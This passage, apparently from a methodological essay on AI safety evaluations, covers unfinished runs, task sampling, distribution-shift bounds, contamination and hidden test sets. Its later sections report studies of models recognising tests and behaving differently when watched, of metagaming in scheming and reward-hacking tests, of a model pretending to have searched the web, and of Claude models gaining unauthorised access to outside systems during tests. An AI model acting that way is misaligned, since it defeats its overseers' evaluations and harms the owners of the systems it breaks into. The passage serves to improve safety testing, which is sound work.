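The aim determines how many factors are worth varying. Van Ginkel and Rippe (2026), in *Are extensive simulation studies always necessary?*, distinguish studies that prove a principle, which need few factors, from studies of robustness, which need more. In either case, they advise against varying too many factors and suggest choosing realistic scenarios and factors with a large expected influence. A proof of concept needs only one setting, but an evaluator who says that an assistant is safe wherever customers use it is claiming robustness.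 The experiments above suggest varying the scaffold and the token limit first.

### Runs that never finish

Siepe and colleagues describe runs that fail to converge as the "missing values" of a simulation study. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent is a run that times out, crashes, hits its token limit or gives an answer the grader can't parse.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 200 times. The agent does something unsafe in 20 runs, and another 40 runs time out before the grader can reach a verdict. The unsafe rate depends on how the evaluator treats the 40 timeouts.

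| Treatment of the 40 timed-out runs | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Drop them | 20 / 160 | 12.5% |
| Assume all would have been unsafe | 60 / 200 | 30% |

A confidence interval does not solve the problem, because it covers only chance variation among the finished runs. The 95% Wilson interval for 20 unsafe runs in 160 extends from 8.2% to 18.5%, well short of 30%. The treatment of timeouts can also reverse a ranking. A second agent with 24 unsafe runs in 200 and no timeouts has a rate of 12%, which is worse than the first agent's 10% over all runs but better than its 12.5% over finished runs. Stenstrom and colleagues found that leaving out failed responses changed the order of the systems in their own data.

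Dropping unfinished runs is safe only if the reason they stopped is unrelated to what the agent was doing. Often it is related, since a complicated attack takes longer than a refusal. Suppose an agent attempts an attack in 30% of runs, half of the attacks time out, and every other run finishes. Of 100 runs, 85 finish and 15 of those contain an attack, so an evaluator who drops the timeouts reports an attack rate of 17.6% instead of 30%. Rerunning each timed-out run until it finishes gives the same 17.6% on average, because the evaluator is still counting only runs that finish.

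Rerunning an attempt is reasonable when the model didn't cause the failure, as when a server is overloaded. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single response from the model took longer than 90 minutes. This doesn't bias the results if the hosting company caused the delays, but it could if unusually long reasoning did. In Anthropic's experiment, the failures were not random. Most of the tasks that crashed under strict memory limits would have failed anyway, so dropping them would have made the agent look better than it was.

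Refusals need their own category. The remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are mostly refusals and runs that exceeded their token limit. In a test of whether an assistant helps criminals, a refusal is the desired result. In a test of whether a model can carry out an attack, a refusal leaves the model's skill unmeasured, and counting it as a failure could make a dangerous model look incapable.

An evaluator should therefore report how many runs each system left unfinished and why. Grading what happened before a run stopped can often reduce the uncertainty. If 10 of the 40 unfinished transcripts already contain an unsafe act, at least 30 of the 200 runs were unsafe, and the range narrows from 10–30% to 15–30%. The evaluator should also choose the main rule before seeing the results and show the outcome under other rules. Gringras did this by planning 18 versions of the main analysis, which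 varied the handling of unreadable answers and the choice of benchmarks and models.

### What may stay secret

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Developers could train on published tasks, and a working exploit could help criminals. NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has already learned them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST is setting up a voluntary programme to test AI models on data their developers haven't seen.

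Evaluators can keep the exact tasks, the answers and the dangerous details of transcripts private. Readers still need the eligibility rule, the number and weight of tasks in each family, the filters, and how many tasks each filter removed. They also need the network rules, the scaffold, the limits, the grading rule, and the number of finished and unfinished runs in each family. Little of this would help someone cheat or carry out an attack. If a detail would help, such as the name of an unpatched program, evaluators can describe it in general terms and say that they have done so.

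With this information, a reader can recalculate the result under different assumptions. Suppose 150 of the 200 runs were on phishing, of which 12 were unsafe, and 50 were on server attacks, of which 8 were unsafe. The overall unsafe rate is 10% if timeouts count as safe. A reader who thinks the two families deserve equal weight can calculate a rate of 12%, and one who doubts that timeouts should count as safe can calculate the range of possible rates.

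If an evaluator keeps her tasks hidden, readers can't check whether the tasks are clear, the grades are right or she followed the procedure she described. Publishing a few randomly chosen tasks helps. She can also publish a hash of the full task file, so that an auditor can later confirm which tasks she used. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. If a program generates the tasks, she can publish the program and keep the seed secret. Others can then draw new tasks from the same distribution, though developers can also practise on them.

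Stenstrom and colleagues keep their 128 tasks sealed but publish their procedure, code, technical requirements and some artificial examples. They also withhold the name of one hosting company, whose terms prohibit benchmarking, and state that outsiders can't reproduce that result. Transcripts are harder to replace. The Princeton researchers examined τ-bench transcripts and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't reveal. If transcripts are too dangerous to publish, an independent auditor could examine them privately instead.

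## Can a task distribution be specified as exactly as simulated data?

A task distribution can be specified as exactly as simulated data if a program with fixed settings generates the tasks. An evaluator can then state the probability of every task, just as a statistician can state the distribution of simulated patients. But an exact specification doesn't show that the tasks resemble real use. The tasks that match real use most closely tend to come from private records that outsiders can't sample.

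### Exact is not the same as representative

Suppose a program writes requests for help with fraud. It makes 60% of them about fake invoices and 40% about romance scams, and fills in names and amounts at random from published lists. Anyone can run it to draw tasks from the same distribution. If 90% of real fraudsters ask about romance scams, the distribution is still exactly specified, but the average harm rate on its tasks may be far from the rate in real use. A random sample of last month's real requests would probably match real use better, even though nobody could write down the process that produced them.

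Simulation studies specify exactly how their data are generated, but this doesn't guarantee that the data are realistic. The most careful example in the review by Morris and colleagues, a study of meta-analysis methods, based its settings on 14,886 published meta-analyses, but most of the other studies in the review used no real data.

Many AI benchmarks have neither kind of rigour. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Bean and colleagues report that 27% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever tasks are easy to get. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws at random within groups. The 27% figure may be too low, because they write elsewhere that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, which adds up to 39%.

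Convenience sampling can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. Students sit AIME, an American mathematics exam, without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on reused AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it solves problems with awkward numbers. More than half the benchmarks at least partly used targeted sampling, in which evaluators define a range of tasks and deliberately pick some from it. An evaluator can describe these choices in detail, but the description doesn't give each task a known probability.

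To show that tasks match real use, an evaluator has to compare them with real tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmark prompts differ from ordinary use, as their designers intended. The prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

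### Four sources of tasks

| Source | What the evaluator can state | Who can draw new tasks | Evidence of a match with real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Instructions and eligibility rule, but not the probability of each task | Anyone who hires similar experts, roughly | The experts' judgement |
| Records of real use | The sampling rule, but not the process behind the records | Whoever holds the records | Strong for recent, ordinary use |
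| Program with set parameters | The probability of every task | Anyone with the program | None, unless the parameters come from real data |
| Language model | Model, instructions, settings and filters | Anyone who can still run the same model | None, without a separate comparison |

Two experts with the same instructions will write different requests, and neither can say how likely she was to write a particular one. An evaluator can specify the process more exactly by listing 50 types of fraud and assigning them to writers at random. She then knows the probability of each type, though the wording still depends on the writer. The evaluator can also have two teams write separate sets of tasks and check whether the scores agree. A clear advantage of using experts is that they can write about attacks that haven't happened yet.

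Records of real use provide the best evidence that a task distribution matches deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. They picked a user's message at random, kept the conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

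Once a model was in use, Williams and colleagues measured the actual rates with the same graders. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. One forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one, rather than from the choice of conversations.

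The sampling rule is exact, including its exclusions, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. But outsiders can't draw the same sample. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent records.

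Morris and colleagues warn that resampling describes only a population exactly like the dataset, and this applies to records of AI use too. Suppose a log contains 200 requests for help with fraud. An evaluator who draws from them 10,000 times will get a precise harm rate for those 200 requests, but she won't learn what fraudsters will ask for once the assistant can send payments. Williams and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show how well the method works when a model gains new kinds of abilities.

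A program that generates tasks is the closest counterpart to a parametric simulation. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia et al., 2026) generates office tasks for command-line agents. Each task has an instruction, a starting state for tools such as the files and calendar, a reference solution, automatic checks and descriptive labels. The program fills in one of 17 scenario templates with details such as the city, recipient and date. In one scenario, some of the work for a product release is already done, and the agent has to add what is missing without duplicating the rest.

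The benchmark has 362 tasks, and anyone with the program can generate more. But users can change the number of tasks per scenario, and Lai and colleagues don't base their own numbers on how often each situation arises in real offices. These numbers can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 45%, and GPT-5.4 scored 41%. Judging from the published percentages, 92 tasks involve repairing a faulty setup and 32 involve passing on information. If those two counts were swapped and the success rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would lead by 52% to 50%.

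Generating more tasks from the same templates also adds less information than their number suggests. Kaur gives the standard correction for n tasks in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group:

effective number of tasks = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

With 17 groups of about 21 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, ClawForge's 362 tasks carry about as much information as 120 independent ones.

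### When the generator is a language model

Language models can write more varied tasks than templates allow. In *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a language model writes harmful requests based on a public database of AI incidents, and automatic checks remove unsuitable ones. Anthropic's tool Bloom also uses language models to write test scenarios.

An evaluator can describe this mechanism completely by specifying the model, its instructions and sampling settings, the source documents, the random seeds and the filters. These determine the probability of every task. But drawing tasks from the distribution requires running the model. If the company that hosts the model withdraws it, the description is still correct, but nobody can use it to produce new tasks.

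Evaluators can still run new systems on the old tasks. But if those tasks leak into training data, nobody can replace them with new ones from the same distribution. Nobody can check whether a surprising result came from an unlucky draw, or confirm that the stated procedure produced the published tasks. Giving the same instructions to another model produces a different distribution.

The distribution can also shift unnoticed if a company changes the model but keeps its name. Deniz and colleagues record the exact identifier of each proprietary model they used, but an identifier doesn't preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Their program also consults its sources on every run, so edits to them can change the tasks. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using a model with downloadable weights and archiving it with the software and source documents.

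While the generator is available, she can measure how much the results vary between draws of tasks. Deniz and colleagues ran their whole procedure three times and got almost the same safety ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. This doesn't show that the tasks match real use, because all three runs share the generator's biases. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that if a generator is biased toward certain topics or phrasings, graders can agree perfectly about tasks that don't represent the intended ability.

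*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for robots and similar systems, concludes that automation often shifts the work a benchmark requires from writing tasks to validating and maintaining them.

### Choosing tasks by their results

Some developers go beyond dropping easy tasks and choose the whole set based on how models perform on it, which partly determines the scores in advance.

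SSP-Bench does this in two stages. While the generator writes tasks, three small models attempt them. If their average accuracy is above a target range, the program asks for harder tasks, and if it is below the range, the program asks for easier ones. A larger panel then attempts every candidate task. If a share p of the panel responds acceptably, then

difficulty = 1 − p

separability = p(1 − p)

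Separability is highest when half the models succeed on a task. The final selection favours tasks that score highly on both measures and differ from one another and from existing tests. It gives the most weight to separability.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 harmful requests. A panel of models helps 2% of the time on 900 of them and 50% of the time on the other 100, so its overall harm rate is 6.8%. If the evaluator keeps only the 100 requests with the highest separability, the panel's harm rate rises to 50%. A new model that behaves like the panel will also score about 50%, mostly because of the filter.

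Deniz and colleagues produce their final rankings with models that took no part in selecting the tasks. They also show that the first stage has little effect, since replacing its three small models with much stronger ones changed the average refusal rate on the finished benchmark by 0.1 percentage points and barely altered the ranking. However, both versions kept the final selection for difficulty and separability. When Deniz and colleagues compared that selection with a random one, they measured how clearly and consistently the tasks separated models, not the average safety rate. The worst model in their main table responded unsafely to 48% of the harmful requests and the best to 0.6%. This is good evidence that the two models differ, but 48% is not an estimate of how often the worst model would help with harmful requests in general.

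Other safety benchmarks use similar filters. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pair each of the 212 risky coding tasks in *V3AST-Bench* with a harmless version. They aimed for pairs in which a small model caused the harm in the risky version and completed the harmless one, and they kept exceptions only for a documented reason. This helps ensure that the harm is possible and the work is doable. But it also makes the small model's harm rate high by design, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 20.9% applies mainly to tasks on which the small model had already caused harm. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a program that selects pairs of images and questions partly for how well they distinguish between models and how readily they elicit harmful responses.

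A filter can also make models look safer. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. The paper notes that this could inflate those families' safety scores and compares those families with models from other families.

OpenAI's data suggest how much information such selection can lose. The company also tests its models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with their random sample. For types of disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the selected prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the random sample.

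Still, random sampling can waste most of its runs on requests that every model refuses. An evaluator can focus on difficult requests without losing the overall rate if she knows each request's probability of selection and weights it by one divided by that probability. In the example with 1,000 requests, she could keep all 100 difficult ones and a random 90 of the other 900, giving each of the 90 a weight of 10. On average, the weighted harm rate is

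( 100 × 50% + 90 × 10 × 2% ) / 1,000 = 6.8%

This takes 190 requests instead of 1,000. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures. Weighting doesn't work if she discards all the easy requests, because it can't account for requests that had no chance of being selected.

### How far apart can the test and real use be?

An evaluator who can't match the target distribution might hope to limit the error by measuring how far away it is. Write P(x) for the probability of task x in the test and Q(x) for its probability in the target distribution. The total variation distance between them is

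TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all tasks

The total variation distance between two task distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no tasks in common. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tasks.

For any score between 0 and 1,

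| average score under P − average score under Q | ≤ TV(P, Q)

*MMLA* (2026), a paper on adaptive learning systems, includes a proof, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives the same result for safety training. The result holds because turning the test distribution into the target means moving probability from some tasks to others, and the share moved equals the distance between the two distributions. The average score changes most if all of that probability moves from tasks with a score of 0 to tasks with a score of 1, in which case the change exactly equals the distance.

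Suppose 70% of the tasks in an agent test are phishing, with a harm rate of 10%, and 30% are attacks on servers, with a harm rate of 40%. In real use the split is 50–50, and the tasks within each group are the same as in the test. The distance is 0.2, so the bound allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. The harm rate is 19% in the test and 25% in real use, so the actual gap is six points.

The same distance gives only a loose bound on the real harm rate when harm is rare. If the test finds a harm rate of 0.1%, the rate in real use could be anywhere from 0% to 20.1%. It would be about 20% if a fifth of real requests were in a language that the evaluator left out and the assistant always helped with those. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.2%, the evaluator would need a distance of 0.001 or less.

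A test with no harmful responses has the same problem. Kaur calculates that zero harmful responses to 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts of the same kind. With a distance of 0.2, the limit for real use is 20.6%. If the evaluator knows nothing about the distance, the test puts no limit on the harm rate in real use. According to *MMLA*, the gap between two systems can change by up to twice the distance, so at a distance of 0.2 a lead of less than 40 points could reverse.

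The distance is also hard to measure. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates it by sorting tasks into a fixed set of categories and comparing how common each one is in the test and in real use. This misses any difference within a category. Suppose the test contains only blunt requests for fraud and real use contains only subtle ones. If both count as "fraud", the estimated distance is 0, but the true distance is 1. Finer categories help, but they require more data. Even with two equally common categories, estimating the difference in frequency with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about two million tasks from each source.

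Stronger assumptions give tighter limits. If the evaluator knew that no request had a harm rate above 1%, a distance of 0.2 could change the average by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an average of 0.1% in testing would mean at most 0.3% in real use. But she would need evidence about the worst requests, which an average doesn't provide.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the gap between two models changes smoothly with difficulty. They place tasks on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and calculate how far, on average, the tasks would have to move to match a target distribution of difficulty. If the gap between the models never changes by more than L times the change in difficulty, the benchmark can misstate the average gap by at most L times this average distance. For example, if L is 0.5 and the distance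 is 0.1, the error is at most five percentage points.

Sun and colleagues analysed 25 benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine. In ten of them, tasks would have to move by an average of at least 0.1 to match an even spread of difficulty. They recommend an even spread only when nothing is known about the intended use, so these results don't show that the benchmarks differ from real use. The smoothness assumption is doubtful for safety, where a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

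The total variation bound covers the worst possible change in use, but actual changes can be much milder. Williams and colleagues isolated the error that comes from forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour with an earlier model's conversations, and the largest they found was a factor of about 2.5. For ordinary chat, checked forecasts like these are more informative than the bound. They are much less reassuring about attackers, who can change their requests as soon as they find one that works.

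### Would a perfect sample be enough?

A test can draw its tasks perfectly from real use and still measure the wrong thing. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measured quantity captures the property it is said to measure. Suppose a weak coding agent finishes 30% of its jobs and leaks a password in a third of the finished jobs, while a strong agent finishes 90% and leaks a password in a sixth of them. Neither leaks a password in the jobs it fails to finish. The weak agent then leaks passwords in 10% of all jobs and the strong agent in 15%. The weak agent does less harm, but only because it gets less done. If "safe" means careful, the harm rate ranks the agents in the wrong order, and better sampling won't fix that. Feng and colleagues address this by scoring safety only on tasks whose harmless version the agent can complete.

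Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that representative sampling is only one requirement. He says developers also need a theoretical reason for their choice of tasks and scoring rule, and should check whether the scores agree with other tests of the same ability. He recommends that they first set out how the ability relates to others, then test whether the scores follow that pattern. This is difficult for safety because people disagree about what "safety" covers. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested, including that of "harmlessness".

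The objection is correct, but an exact description of the tasks and scoring is still useful because it lets other people see where the measured quantity differs from the intended property. For example, Deniz and colleagues compared their safety ranking with one from an existing leaderboard that averages nine tests, and found a correlation of almost exactly zero. Seven of the tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two measure whether its output contains harmful language, and a model that often refuses produces little text for them to score. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.67. Deniz and colleagues could find this problem because they knew what each test measured and had its separate scores. From the overall average alone, they could have seen only that the rankings disagreed.

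An exact description of a task distribution shows readers only the choices it contains. A reader of the ClawForge templates can object that an important office task is missing or has too little weight, then change the settings and rerun the test. But she can't learn from the templates whether finishing such tasks correctly is what an employer means by a reliable agent. To find out, she would need to compare the scores with how the same agents perform in real offices.

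## What changes when the system can recognise or learn the test?

A simulation study can assume that a statistical method works the same way on simulated and real data. One failure in 20 trials gives a Wilson interval from 0.9% to 23.6% whether the trials were real or simulated, because the formula doesn't use the source of the data. An AI system's input often contains clues about whether it comes from a test or from real use, and the system may respond to those clues. The test's questions may also have been in the system's training data.

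### Two response probabilities for one task

Write ρ_test(x) for the probability of a harmful response to task x in the test, and ρ_use(x) for the probability in real use. If the test draws tasks with probabilities P(x) and real use with probabilities Q(x), the error in the test's average harm rate is

Σ P(x) ρ_test(x) − Σ Q(x) ρ_use(x) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) ρ_test(x) + Σ Q(x) (ρ_test(x) − ρ_use(x))

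The first sum on the right comes from an unrepresentative choice of tasks, and the total variation distance limits its size. The second sum remains even when P and Q are identical, so a perfect random sample of real tasks can still give the wrong rate.

A language model has the same response probabilities whenever its complete input and settings are the same. The two probabilities differ because x is only the evaluator's description of the task. The complete input also contains details she may not have thought about, such as an inbox with only three emails.

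Morris and colleagues warn statisticians not to confuse the information available to the person running a simulation with the information available to the method being tested. If a researcher's program gives a method the true spread of the data, which no analyst would have, the method will look better than it is in practice. In the fraud test, the evaluator knows that no fraudster is waiting for a reply. If assistant A can work that out, it has information that only the evaluator was meant to have.

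Suppose A treats 60% of test requests and 5% of real requests as tests. It helps with 0.5% of the requests it treats as tests and 4% of the others. Its harm rate is then 1.9% in the test and 3.8% in use, so it passes the company's 3% limit and exceeds it after release. In general, if a is the share of requests that the system treats as tests, h₁ its harm rate on those and h₀ its harm rate on the rest,

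harm rate in use − harm rate in test = (a_test − a_use) × (h₀ − h₁)

The gap is zero if the system is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect what it does. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about whether the system recognises the test and how recognition affects its behaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, and its share of "test" answers was the transcript's score. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

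Part of such a score can reflect writing style. In a separate experiment, six models judged real-use transcripts from the same six models. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. It would have explained none if recognition depended only on whether a transcript was a test.

Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation when GPT-5.2 judged its own transcripts. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers work. The table compares real use, their simulated deployment and two kinds of alignment test. Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its developers, and reward-hacking tests check whether it games its score.

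| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The gap between the first two rows matters because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat the rate of recognition when asked directly as an upper bound and the rate of spontaneous mentions as a lower bound. For the scheming tests, these bounds put a_test anywhere from 27% to 100%. The upper bound assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

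*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares spontaneous mentions of being tested in a developer's safety tests with those in real traffic, and warns that a system's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of a test. Discarding the runs in which the system mentions a test may therefore not solve the problem. Suppose A mentions its suspicion in only half of the requests it treats as tests. After the evaluator discards that half, 70% of all requests remain, and A silently treated 30 of every 70 as tests. The measured harm rate rises from 1.9% to 2.5%, which is still under the limit and well short of the true 3.8%.

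Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use it to look for signs that the model recognises a test, without relying on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the classifier may be detecting only the prompts' format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked open models to identify tests among prompts that varied format and purpose separately. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.68 on ordinary transcripts to 0.51 on these prompts, because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format a test. This helps evaluators, because they can change a prompt's format more easily than its purpose.

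### Effects on behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also measured whether such cues change what models do. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a sentence saying that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% of those with a sentence saying that the situation was real. Identical harmless prompts produced differences of about 0.1 percentage points, so random variation in the test software can't explain these drops.

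Nayan and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks make models look safer than they are. Their average results support this only weakly, since telling the models that the situation was real made them slightly more cautious than telling them about a grader. The better evidence is that describing requests as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Still, only 21 of 140 comparisons were statistically significant, the models were small by current standards, and announcing a test is different from leaving a model to detect one. How well a model recognised tests also predicted most of the other measures poorly, so a recognition score can't replace measuring behaviour.

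The "Safety Validity Gap" is the absolute difference in a safety measure between two matched contexts. A report should also give the sign of the difference, because recognition can make a model behave worse as well as better. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake. Here h₁ is higher than h₀, so the test could overstate the harm in real use.

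A model that concludes it is in a simulation during these runs is correct, and Anthropic points out that it can't remove this confound. But the conclusion may also be an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the original incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Both a statement such as "this is a simulation" and the absence of one are therefore imperfect measures of what drives a model's actions.

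UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which concerns a separate incident, recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. One reason is that some models also mention simulations in real deployment. In the formula, a_use isn't zero, so what a model does when it wrongly suspects a test is part of its behaviour in use.

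### Making tests harder to recognise

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish signs of a test in the environment, such as an implausible user, from signs in the task itself. They built a test environment that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it tasks taken from their institute's everyday use of that agent. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the test environment and one from real use, and asked them to pick the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

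The same environment was easier to recognise as a test when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because few models have had such an opportunity in real work. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion does no harm if the same tasks also arise in deployment, where they would arouse the same suspicion. In that case, a_test and a_use are equal. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that so far exist only in tests.

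Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) applies this distinction to Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and the software. A classifier now checks each message for realism before the tested model sees it, and Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to include more background and less obvious temptations. On Claude models, the two changes together cut spontaneous mentions of testing by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new scenarios alone. Anthropic expects silent recognition to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

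As a side effect of the changes, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked the subtler temptations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs in which it notices an opportunity. If it notices the opportunity in all 100 runs of the old test but only 50 of 100 runs of the new one, its measured rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who makes a test more realistic should therefore report how often the system noticed the opportunity.

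She should also report how she handled retries. In Petri, the testing model can roll a conversation back and try a different approach when the tested model's output expresses suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose suspicion appears in half of all attempts, independently, and the testing model retries after each suspicious attempt, up to a total of three attempts per scenario. Then suspicion appears at some point in 50% of scenarios, but in the final attempt in only 12.5%. Souly and colleagues report separate results for the final attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts.

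Tests built from real conversations come closest to matching real use, as the table of GPT-5.2's results shows. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. When a new model is tested before release, the earlier turns come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model persisted even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages, so a new model might detect the difference.

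Tests of agents need a realistic environment as well as a realistic conversation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then used a second model to distinguish the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. It identified the simulation as real 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code and records of past tool responses.

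A report can state the recognition rate for its own test and for a sample of real use, measured with the same questions and detector. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores beside safety results. The rate for the test alone is hard to interpret because the size of the error depends on the difference between the two rates.

### Training on the test and selecting by it

Contamination occurs when test items enter a system's training data. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's 200 tasks have leaked, and a model solves 90% of those but 60% of the others. Its overall score of 67.5% is correct as benchmark accuracy, because the model does solve that share of the tasks. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, it is 7.5 points too high, and running the tasks again won't reveal the error.

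In a test of dangerous skills, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test of refusals, it can make the model look safer, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests. Contamination also makes it easier for the model to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification of the clues that models mention in their reasoning, which includes memory of well-known benchmarks.

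A developer can also fit a system to a benchmark without training on its items, by testing many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose every version of an assistant has a true harm rate of 4%, and the developer runs 1,000 requests on each. One version has about a 4% chance of scoring below the 3% limit by luck. With 20 versions and independent errors, the chance that at least one scores below the limit is 56%. If the developer reports only that version's score, with an ordinary confidence interval, the report will be misleading even though the test ran as described.

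In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. They recommend keeping the versions of the systems under test fixed and using benchmarks that resist contamination. A report can also state when each task first became public, when the model's training data ends, and how many versions the developer scored before choosing one. Outsiders usually can't check that number. The best correction is to retest the chosen version on new tasks that played no part in the choice.

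### Hidden test sets

If developers can't see the tasks, they can't train on them. NIST hides the tasks from developers in its voluntary testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which it announced in July 2026. PYMNTS reports that the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so the programme doesn't yet test for dangerous behaviour. Researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. NIST warns against using early results, which come from only a few datasets, to predict performance in all real applications.

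Hiding the tasks doesn't make them hard to recognise. Two of the test sets in Williams and colleagues' study were private to OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 still labelled 98.9% and 99.5% of the runs as tests. Secrecy doesn't prevent selection either, because a company that submits 20 versions needs only their scores to pick the one that scored highest by chance. The organisation that holds the data should therefore limit submissions and publish how many each developer made.

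Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding ambiguous requests or wrong grades. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing old tasks with their grades once she has replaced them with new ones from the same distribution.

### When the stated conditions were wrong

A complete description of a test can be false. Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A report that copied the test's specification would have wrongly listed network access as "none".

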